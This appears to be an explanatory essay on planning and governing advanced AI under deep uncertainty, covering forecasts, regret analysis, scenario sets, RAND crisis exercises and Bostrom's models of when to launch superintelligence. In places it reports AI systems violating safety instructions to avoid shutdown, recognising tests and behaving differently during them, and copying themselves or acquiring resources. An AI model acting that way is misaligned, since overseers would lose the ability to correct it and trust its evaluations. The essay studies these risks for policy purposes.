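# Long-term planning and global governance as responses to advanced AI risk

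## Why plan decades ahead for advanced AI, and why is it hard?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans, or better. It could speed up science and medicine and raise living standards, but it could also do harm too great for any government to repair. Nobody knows when it will arrive in full strength or in what form. Long-term planning means preparing for it over years and decades despite this uncertainty, by deciding how a country will find out what the systems can do, which rules will apply at what point, who will enforce them, and what to ask of other countries.

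Such a plan contains laws, but also budgets, trained staff, prepared responses to events that may never happen, and the conditions under which the government would change course. A single law sets duties at one date, such as requiring a company to test a model before release, and stays the same until the legislature amends it. Global governance leaves states sovereign and works through treaties, technical standards and regular consultation, whereas a world government could compel states to comply. Aviation is governed in a similar way, with countries licensing their own pilots but following common rules in the air. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* counts "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions" as governance, both local and global, so the subject includes companies' internal safety rules as well as treaties.

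### Basic terms and the present state of AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train these systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

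In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human help. The company judges that this has not happened and is not inevitable. But AI already does much of the work, and Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the working hours of interactive AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal) outnumbered those of employees by six to one. Volume of code is a poor measure of scientific progress, however, and the same researchers found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything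 their agents produce. Human attention therefore limits both the speed-up and how closely people can supervise the agents. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that some in the field expect the automation of AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effect would be so dramatic.

Test scores also show how quickly AI is advancing. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty experts, compiled them in its July *Preliminary Report*. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the best models answered about 95 per cent of questions correctly in spring 2026, up from 36 per cent in 2023. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the top score on the first three tiers rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in spring 2026. Developers have released newer systems since then.

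### Benefits and risks

The benefits of AI are easiest to see in systems that do one job. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use them. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, alongside an existing care network that could treat patients. People hope for larger benefits from general systems. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* mainly to warn, but they also think AI could help humanity cure diseases and protect ecosystems, and they call the opportunities "immense".

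Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Bengio and colleagues trace it to training. Developers reward a system for behaviour that approximates what they want but rarely captures all of it, and the training data leave out situations that the system will later meet. A capable system may therefore pursue a goal that nobody chose, and it could acquire money, win people's trust or copy itself to other servers along the way. People might also hand control over, because companies and armies that pay humans to check AI decisions may lose to competitors that stop checking. These researchers think the worst outcome is human extinction, which makes loss of control an existential risk, meaning one that threatens extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories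 have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. These experiments show that the behaviour can occur, but they cannot establish how often it would occur in ordinary use or how far a system would get.

Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose. The best-documented example is in computer security, where the same skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. With the help of advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. An attacker with the same models could have searched for the same bugs. The UN panel is less sure about biological weapons. It says that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that the extent of the danger remains "poorly understood".

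A third worry is that a few countries and companies will own most of the technology. The United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15 per cent, and private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. The UN panel warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture" and weaken democratic accountability. Some remedies for the other risks make this one worse, because a government that restricts dangerous systems to a few supervised groups gives those groups more power.

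The economic disruption from AI could be mild or enormous. In one full-automation scenario that the UN panel cites, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from around 60 per cent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 per cent of tasks. Present data show nothing like this. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that institutions shape the outcome.

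### Why private incentives do not settle the matter

Companies have their own reasons to avoid disasters, which could bring lawsuits, drive away customers, and harm their staff along with everyone else. Leading developers have held back models that crossed their internal risk thresholds. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage it does to others.

Suppose six more months of testing would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The testing would be worth $100 billion to society, but at most $10 billion to the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion. If the delay cost the company $30 billion in sales, it would have a financial reason to skip the tests, even though society would gain more than three times that amount from them.

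Competition makes the problem worse. A careful developer that waits may lose customers and investors to a careless rival without preventing the dangerous system from being built. Bengio and colleagues expect companies, militaries and governments under this pressure to cut corners, "leaving society to deal with the consequences". Customers cannot easily reward careful firms because they cannot tell which firms are careful. Developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Countries are also tempted to cut corners to compete with one another, and the UN panel argues that shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom among states as well as firms.

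### Three problems of timing

If the market does not produce enough caution, governments have to decide when to step in. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described why the timing is difficult, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could easily change its course but cannot yet tell which course is harmful. By the time the harms are clear, jobs, investments and other technologies depend on it, so change is slow and expensive.

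AI is quickly becoming entrenched. By the UN panel's figures, the largest cloud companies spent roughly $150 billion on capital projects in 2023 and are projected to spend $770 billion in 2026, and over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Some steps are irreversible immediately. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a model kept on the developer's servers is easier to withdraw. The Collingridge dilemma is therefore a tendency whose strength depends partly on choices companies and governments are making now. Governments can also fund research to understand AI earlier than they otherwise would.

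Another difficulty is that legislatures, agencies and courts move more slowly than the technologies they regulate, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". One study that the UN panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if a law took two years to go from first draft to taking effect, leading systems would by then be able to complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when drafting began. Task length is only a rough guide to danger, and the trend may change. But the kind of product also changes, and rules written for chatbots that answer questions are a poor fit for agents that use software and run code by themselves.

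Faster legislation would help only to a limited extent, because a rule that lawmakers rush out for last year's product becomes outdated just as quickly. Bengio and colleagues instead propose writing rules before AI has the capabilities they cover. Strict requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached a stated milestone, and would relax if progress slowed.

Even a government that could legislate overnight would need to know what to legislate about. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This resembles Collingridge's point about early ignorance. With AI, the tests used to gather evidence are also failing. Models score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.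 The answers may also have been in some models' training data. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a model that passes a safety test may be safe or may have detected that it was being tested.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, went further in the press release that the United Nations (2026) issued with the report, saying that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Bengio also led the 2024 paper, so the two documents are not wholly independent, although the panel's report records a broad consensus among members from every region. The report describes the dilemma as "serious but not insurmountable" and identifies better tests, monitoring after release and incident reporting as ways to get evidence sooner.

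The dilemma alone does not justify governments restricting AI first and learning about it later. Waiting is most dangerous where the harm would be hard to reverse, but a rule based on a wrong guess has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues hold that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". This is easy to accept for cheap preparation, such as hiring people who can test models, but their short paper does not supply the argument needed to extend it to limits on a whole industry.

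### How far forecasts diverge

Planning is also harder because governments do not know how long they have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction. The survey asked about a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and 2047 for superforecasters.

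The expert figures assume that there will be such an agreement. Counting the 20 per cent chance that there won't be, they imply odds of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, with even odds in the later 2050s. This range is the case for planning over decades, because people may lose interest in preparations that assume 2035 long before they are needed, and preparations that assume 2060 may come a generation late.

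Some evidence suggests that the panel's dates are too late, or at least that they mark the wrong event. AI could upend many occupations well before it beat top professionals in all of them, and the same experts gave a combined 35 per cent chance that its impact by 2040 would rank with that of agriculture or the rise of humans. They also predicted the longest software task, measured in hours of human work, that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, testers had already measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

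People who build AI systems expect them to advance much faster than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that when the researchers entered the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median member of the public implied American economic growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, and the median employee 17.1 per cent.

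Anthropic's employees chose to work there and profit if they are right, so their optimism should be discounted. They also use AI tools more intensively than almost anyone. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 26 per cent of the public say that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own job also expect higher unemployment. The link is about equally strong in each, so the two groups seem to think about the labour market in similar ways.

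Economic forecasts would differ widely even if forecasters agreed on the pace of AI progress. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1 per cent over ten years, while intermediate ones have the whole economy 5 to 7 per cent larger over the same period. The UN panel also cites a large survey that asked economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters for predictions under slower and faster AI progress. The vast majority of the disagreement was within these scenarios, as respondents differed about the effects on the labour market even when they were told how capable AI systems would become.

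## How can governments plan when experts disagree about what is coming?

A government could design its policy around the forecast it finds most convincing, an approach analysts call "predict-then-act". This works where the past is a good guide to the future, but it works badly under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) point out in the introduction to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that people may also disagree about how much each outcome matters, and may change their minds during the life of a plan. Advanced AI fits this description well, since forecasts of its arrival and economic effects vary widely.

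The Channel Tunnel shows the risk of planning for one future. Most forecasts of its passenger traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, it still carried fewer passengers than predicted. More careful calculation would not have fixed the forecasts, because the forecasters had assumed that the competition would stay the same.

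With AI, readers can also mistake a story for a forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* is a detailed story of AI reaching human level and beyond within a few years. It was roughly the outcome they thought most likely, but their median dates for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035. They first explained this in a footnote, then moved it to the foreword to make their views clearer.

### Testing a policy in several futures

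The alternative is to start with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail. In a chapter of the same book, Robert Lempert of RAND, an American research organisation, calls this an "agree-on-decisions" approach. People who expect different futures can sometimes support the same policy if it would work in all of them.

Suppose a government is considering a rule that every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of compute must pass a government safety test before release. Planners would begin by describing several plausible futures that differ in ways the government cannot control. In one, the most dangerous models are always the largest. In another, new methods make small models dangerous too. In a third, progress stalls. The planners would then work out how the rule would perform in each future, without having to estimate how likely each one is. The rule works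 well in the first future and does little harm in the third, but it fails in the second because it doesn't cover small models. RAND's version of this method, called robust decision making, uses computers to test a policy in a great many futures and then looks for the conditions that distinguish the futures where it succeeds from those where it fails.

The failure exposes what planners call a load-bearing assumption, one that would make the plan fail if it were wrong. Here, the assumption is that models built with more compute are more dangerous. The government can try to keep this true, for instance by persuading developers not to publish techniques that make small models dangerous. It can also hedge by giving its testers legal power to examine models of any size.

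Finally, the planners choose a signpost to watch and a trigger value at which the government will act. They might decide that once any model below the compute threshold matches last year's best score on a test of hacking skill, the government will lower the threshold within 90 days. Settling this early helps because companies with businesses built around the old threshold will later have reasons to dispute every warning sign. A trigger can also loosen a policy. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

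This takes more work than ordinary analysis, but Marchau and colleagues think it is likely to be worthwhile when uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the government has many options. A ministry facing one simple choice can manage with a few scenarios and careful argument.

### A worked example of regret

Planners who want a policy that does tolerably well in every scenario need a way to measure failure. One measure is regret, the gap between what a policy achieves in a given scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there. A cautious planner can choose the policy whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

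Suppose a government can keep rules light, build capacity, or require a strict licence for every frontier model. Building capacity means hiring people who can test models and preparing emergency powers, while leaving most development unrestricted. The payoffs below are invented, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Dangerous world | Fast and benign world | Slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
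| Light rules | −100 (90) | 50 (0) | 20 (0) | 90 |
| Building capacity | −40 (30) | 45 (5) | 18 (2) | 30 |
| Strict licensing | −10 (0) | 10 (40) | 10 (10) | 40 |

In the dangerous world, strict licensing does best, with a result of −10, while light rules have a regret of 90 and capacity a regret of 30. In the fast and benign world, light rules do best and strict licensing has a regret of 40. Capacity is not the best policy in any world, but it is chosen because its largest regret, 30, is lower than that of any other policy. A planner who was sure of the fast and benign world would choose light rules instead, gaining 5 points over capacity if the forecast was right and losing 60 if the world turned out to be dangerous.

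Suppose that preparation works less well than hoped, and capacity yields −60 in the dangerous world instead of −40. Its largest regret rises to 50, compared with 40 for strict licensing, so licensing becomes the better choice by this measure. The two policies tie if capacity yields −50. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a well-prepared government could prevent without having restricted AI beforehand. Supporters of preparation and supporters of precaution disagree about that amount, and nobody has measured it.

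The regret rule has its own weaknesses. It ignores probabilities even when people have some idea of them. If the dangerous world had a 20 per cent chance and the others 40 per cent each, capacity would average 13.2 points, even with the worse figure of −60, while light rules would average 8 and strict licensing 6. The rule would still pick strict licensing, which has the lowest average. The rule can also change its answer when somebody adds an option that no one would choose. If the options included a reckless subsidy for AI companies that scored −200, 70 and 20 in the three worlds, the regret of strict licensing in the benign world would rise to 60. The largest regret of capacity would stay at 50, so the rule would pick capacity again. A regret table is therefore more useful for finding the number a decision depends on than for making the decision.

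### Two sets of scenarios for AI

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is one of the more systematic sets of AI scenarios. CFG listed 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine, dropping those that were mainly causes or effects of others. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. For automated AI research, the threshold is that AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. The nine questions allow 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with the help of 20 experts. It considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously.

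The result was five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and in whether one actor or many control it. In "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and becomes a useful set of narrow tools. In "Big AI", a few companies sell capable agents and gain great power over everyone else. In "Diplomacy", AI advances quickly for a few years until a serious accident slows development. In "Arms Race", the United States and China back rival projects. In "Take-off", automated research leads to superintelligence.

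The paired endings are useful for testing policies. In one ending of "Plateau", an enormous training run in 2027 disappoints, investors lose interest, and cheap open models spread while people have time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds. A rival company soon publishes the weights of a similar model, outsiders remove its safeguards, and criminals use it to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. A policy of promoting open models works well in the first ending but badly in the second. Strong cyber defences help in both, and CFG draws a similar lesson.

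CFG stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025, and "Plateau" now fits the evidence poorly. In that scenario, models make basic reasoning errors in 2026 and progress flattens by the end of the year, whereas the test scores that the UN panel compiled rose steeply. A planner should treat this mismatch as a signpost and drop that version, keeping only the possibility that progress stalls later.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four paths the world might take. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit focused on the danger of AI smarter than humans. In their "Light-Touch" world, companies develop AI rapidly with little government interference. In a "US National Project", the US government develops superintelligence itself and tries to control AI development everywhere. Under "Threat of Sabotage", great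 powers limit one another's AI by threatening to disrupt any project that becomes too advanced. Barnett and Scher favour an "Off Switch", in which the world builds the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. A halt would follow at some point and might last decades.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as lasting tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
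| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher's preferred path, a halt, has the best or joint-best rating in every column, which should make readers suspicious. The ratings leave out the benefits that a halt would delay and the chance that countries would refuse to join, although Barnett and Scher list "slow AI benefits" and "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. They also rate the halt as if it would succeed, but a failed attempt would leave the world on one of the other paths.

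The distinction between the Off Switch and the halt is more persuasive than the ratings. Building the means to stop AI does not commit anyone to using them. It has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known, and the same monitoring could help against terrorism. But Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a government could abuse such powers for authoritarian ends.

Whether one of these paths counts as a policy depends on who is planning. The US government can choose whether to start a national project, but Canada or the European Union has to treat such a project as one possible scenario in which its own policies must work.

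### What preparation would help in most futures?

RAND puts officials into an imaginary crisis to learn what they would wish they had prepared. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

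The players wanted to mobilise against China near Taiwan if it had attacked, but they needed its help to lock down networks quickly if a rogue AI was responsible. These responses were incompatible, so the players looked for "no-regret" ones that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. They also wished the government already had backup systems, a response plan, and people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model.

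"No regret" is too generous a name for some of these measures. Isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who relies on it, and the same players asked for estimates of the economic damage from emergency measures because they had none. In the regret table, building capacity carries a small regret in both harmless worlds. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* sets a stricter standard, under which an investment should benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Disease surveillance nearly meets it because it would also catch natural outbreaks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists disease surveillance among the capabilities proposed in an exercise about a biological threat.

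Governments have more reason to build a capability that players want in very different crises than one that helps in a single scenario. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, about a race between China and an American company, the players had to judge whether technical claims about AI were true. Officials who could examine a model themselves would have helped there, as well as in the cyberattack scenario. However, the exercises show what people think they would need, not whether it would work. RAND also wrote all the scenarios. Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 sessions in a year but only nine scenarios, so many of the sessions repeat the same assumptions with different players.

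Smith and colleagues expect American policy to develop mainly through crises, because the effects of AI are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all in advance. Even if they are right, the government can still decide beforehand what to have ready when a crisis comes. Some people who want faster progress also accept the need to prepare for several futures. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, proposes projects to speed up science with AI, and one of its principles is to adapt to deep uncertainty while working to reduce it. Guarding against one danger can increase another. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists both economic and military decline from adopting AI too slowly and the gradual displacement of human decision-makers from adopting it too much.

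### What should a plan try to achieve?

Testing a policy requires criteria for success, and people disagree about those as well. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for criteria that people with different politics could share. They assume rather than argue that superintelligence is coming, and ask how its unusual features should change what people want from policy.

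Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve aims using what they call a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map covered in arrows. Each arrow shows which way new circumstances should move people who start from that political position. If someone now gives economic equality an emphasis of X, then under circumstances Y they should give it an emphasis of f<sub>Y</sub>(X). The approach works only if f is reasonably simple. If every ideology moved in its own direction, f would just be a list of each ideology's shift.

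| Feature of superintelligence | Aim that follows from it |
|---|---|
| It could greatly increase wealth, health and lifespan | Reach safe superintelligence, soon enough for people now alive to benefit |
| It could destroy humanity | Develop reliable safety techniques and encourage caution |
| Rivals could race, or cheap weapons of mass destruction could spread | Be able to impose drastic controls if nothing else would prevent catastrophe |
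| Change could outrun institutions | Limit chaos and conflict |
| Everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it | Give everyone a share of the benefits |
| Great wealth would make generosity cheap | Guarantee at least a small share for widely acceptable causes |
| Wealth and power could concentrate or change hands, and nobody knows who would gain | Preserve continuity and social safety nets |
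| Digital minds might suffer unnoticed | Prevent their mistreatment |
| Digital minds could copy themselves very quickly | Coordinate decisions about creating new ones |
| Familiar assumptions may fail, and the issues are highly technical | Put wise and technically competent people in charge |
| Events could move very fast | Decide quickly, or be able to slow development down |
| Old principles may stop working | Adapt laws and norms |

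The argument for sharing the benefits is that people would bear the risk without having consented to it. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear her part of the risk, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to receive part of the gains. The argument for guaranteeing a minimum of generosity is that, in a much richer world, it would matter much more that the rich give something than that they give a lot. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would take 5 per cent of output.

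Some familiar principles would need new safeguards. Consent normally makes a deal acceptable, but it would mean little if an AI system could persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might then need their own AI adviser before a contract could bind them. Elections would also need safeguards if digital minds could vote, because a candidate's digital supporters could win by copying themselves.

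The aims conflict, and Bostrom and colleagues do not rank them. Drastic controls might require intensive surveillance or a single world authority, which would be hard to reconcile with preventing a concentration of power. Most of the aims would lose their urgency if superintelligence did not arrive. A government can use them as a checklist of outcomes to examine in each scenario, but it must still decide how much each one matters.

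### Objections to planning with scenarios

People who write scenarios can build their own opinions into them and then present those opinions as findings. One of CFG's main lessons is that AI futures without disruption are unlikely, but its own team had chosen which futures to keep. The team also left out worlds where powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A government that tested a ban on open models against this set alone would therefore underestimate the ban's downsides. Marchau and colleagues cite research showing that scenario writers can also be biased towards caution, as they tend to stay close to business as usual and seldom consider sudden breaks.

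One remedy is to publish the choices, as CFG did, so that critics can find the gaps. Outside reviewers can also help, as when CFG's team first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, then added a long standoff after experts objected. A more ambitious remedy is to use computers. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes generating thousands of scenarios and looking for policies that do well in almost all of them. This would reduce the influence of any one storyteller, but it still requires a model of how the world works. Flood planners can take much of their model from physics. There is no accepted model of how a law changes the course of AI research, so analysts would have to try many rival models, and they could still leave out something none of them had thought of.

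A more basic objection is that nobody can know the long-term effects of anything a government does. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) takes this seriously, and recalls the experts who declared that humans would never fly. It argues that governments can still ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests across many possible futures, without knowing which one will occur.

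Lempert illustrates the difference with a dispute at RAND in 1982. While a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics there challenged their colleagues in combat simulation to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. Lempert thinks the sceptics should have asked whether the models could help the British decide which forces to take.

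This reply works when planners can at least list the main possibilities and say whether an action would help or harm in each. It is weaker when they cannot. A worldwide power to stop AI, for example, might prevent a catastrophe or help a tyrant stay in office, and adding more scenarios does not reveal which is more likely. In such cases it is sensible to prefer steps whose effects show up within a few years and which a later government can reverse. A national team that tests AI models meets both conditions, since outsiders can check its results and a legislature can close it. A permanent global enforcement body is much harder to undo, so its supporters need stronger evidence than a set of scenarios can provide.

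## What would delaying advanced AI cost, and what risk would justify it?

Delaying advanced AI would mean going without any benefits it would have brought in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Delay could also reduce income. If AI would raise economic growth from 2 to 3.8 per cent a year, a ten-year delay would leave the economy about a sixth smaller at the end of the decade than it would otherwise have been. But the delay would give developers and governments time to make AI safer.

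About 8.2 billion people are alive, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Delaying advanced AI by a year would result in at most 62 million deaths that it could have prevented. Counting only deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. Philosophers and economists have refined this rough comparison, and their conclusions range from launching at once to waiting for decades.

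### Launch now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who already exist, an approach called a person-affecting view. He does not defend it as the whole of ethics, and he leaves future generations for separate work. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, the comparison many people make, because everyone alive will otherwise die within decades.

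His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

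(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the right-hand side would stay at 40 but the 1,400 would become 60, and the highest acceptable risk would be one third.

The general version uses the yearly risk of death before the launch, m₀, and after a successful one, m₁. A constant yearly risk m gives an average remaining life of 1/m years. Weights q₀ and q₁ stand for the quality of life before and after. Launching is better than never launching if

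x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97 to 98.6 per cent in the main case, and from one third to two thirds in the case with 20 extra years.

The 97 per cent figure comes almost entirely from assuming that life would become 35 times as long. It also depends on a choice between launching now and never launching, which is artificial because a society that can launch now can usually launch later, when the risk may be lower.

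### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, p, at a continuous rate k. Waiting a little longer, for a short time dt, lowers the risk by kp dt, and removing risk is worth 1/m₁ years of life per unit. People also live through the wait itself, which adds dt years. But a share m₀ dt of them die before the launch, and each loses the (1 − p)/m₁ years that they could have expected from it. The gains and losses are equal when

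kp/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If the initial risk p₀ is above the threshold p*, the best waiting time is (1/k) ln(p₀/p*). If it is below p*, waiting makes people worse off on average.

If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400, the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety progresses at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, the launch should happen after roughly 9.5 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

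| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance of living until then | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 years | 30% | 88% | 866 |
| 9.5 years | 19% | 79% | 899 |
| 20 years | 7% | 61% | 807 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 428 |

Waiting 9.5 years to launch advanced AI adds almost 200 years to the average person's expected life, compared with launching it immediately. Waiting 50 years makes the launch nearly safe, but most people now alive would die before it happened.

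Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the wait. At 100 per cent a year, the best delay is three years, because little risk remains to be removed after that. At 2 per cent a year, the best delay is zero, because people die faster than the launch becomes safer. The longest waits come from a high initial risk that falls slowly. If the risk starts at 90 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best delay is 26 years, and the risk at launch is still 69 per cent. The formula can favour such a dangerous launch because it selects the date that maximises average lifespan, even when every available option is very bad.

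### Impatience and fear of a gamble

People may care less about years of life far in the future. Bostrom accounts for this by adding a discount rate to the denominator of the formula for p*. At 3 per cent a year, the wait in the example grows from 9.5 to 11.6 years, because discounting reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would bring but barely changes the weight given to the danger of dying soon.

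Discounting has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better. If it were twice as good, the same 3 per cent rate would shorten the wait to 6.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner. But even if the future were infinitely good, the best policy in this example would be to wait until the risk had fallen to 35 per cent, because launching slightly later would improve the chance of reaching that future.

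People may also dislike the gamble itself. Few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this aversion with a formula from health economics in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. In the discounted example with a doubled quality of life, the formula lengthens the wait from 6.7 to about 8.5 years. With fixed lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, it lowers the limit in the now-or-never test only from 97 to 93 per cent. The effect is small because the formula assumes mild aversion and the prize is so large.

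### The case for a pause at the end

So far, safety has improved at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would more likely improve in a burst once developers had the finished system. Until then, researchers have to study weaker models and guess which methods will carry over. Once they had the finished system, they could examine it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, a few years at the earlier pace, and slow progress after that.

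Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to finish the system and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. In many versions of the model, it is also better to finish the system sooner than developers otherwise would, because each year of research improves safety more once the system exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Developers can also adjust the length of the pause as evidence comes in. In another version, the finished system's risk is unknown at first and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the system's actual risk at that moment. The average risk is 50 per cent before any test. Leaving aside the improvements between tests, one pass would lower it to about 20 per cent and a second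 to about 12 per cent, while a failure at the first test would raise it to about 80 per cent. Under the best policy, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow.

This policy depends on tests that a model cannot pass just by recognising that it is being tested, and on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom observes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead of its rivals, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. The case for speed in the early years therefore depends on how likely a later pause is. If competition prevented one, hurrying towards the finished system would bring the danger forward without the burst of safety research that was supposed to justify the hurry.

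### Counting future generations

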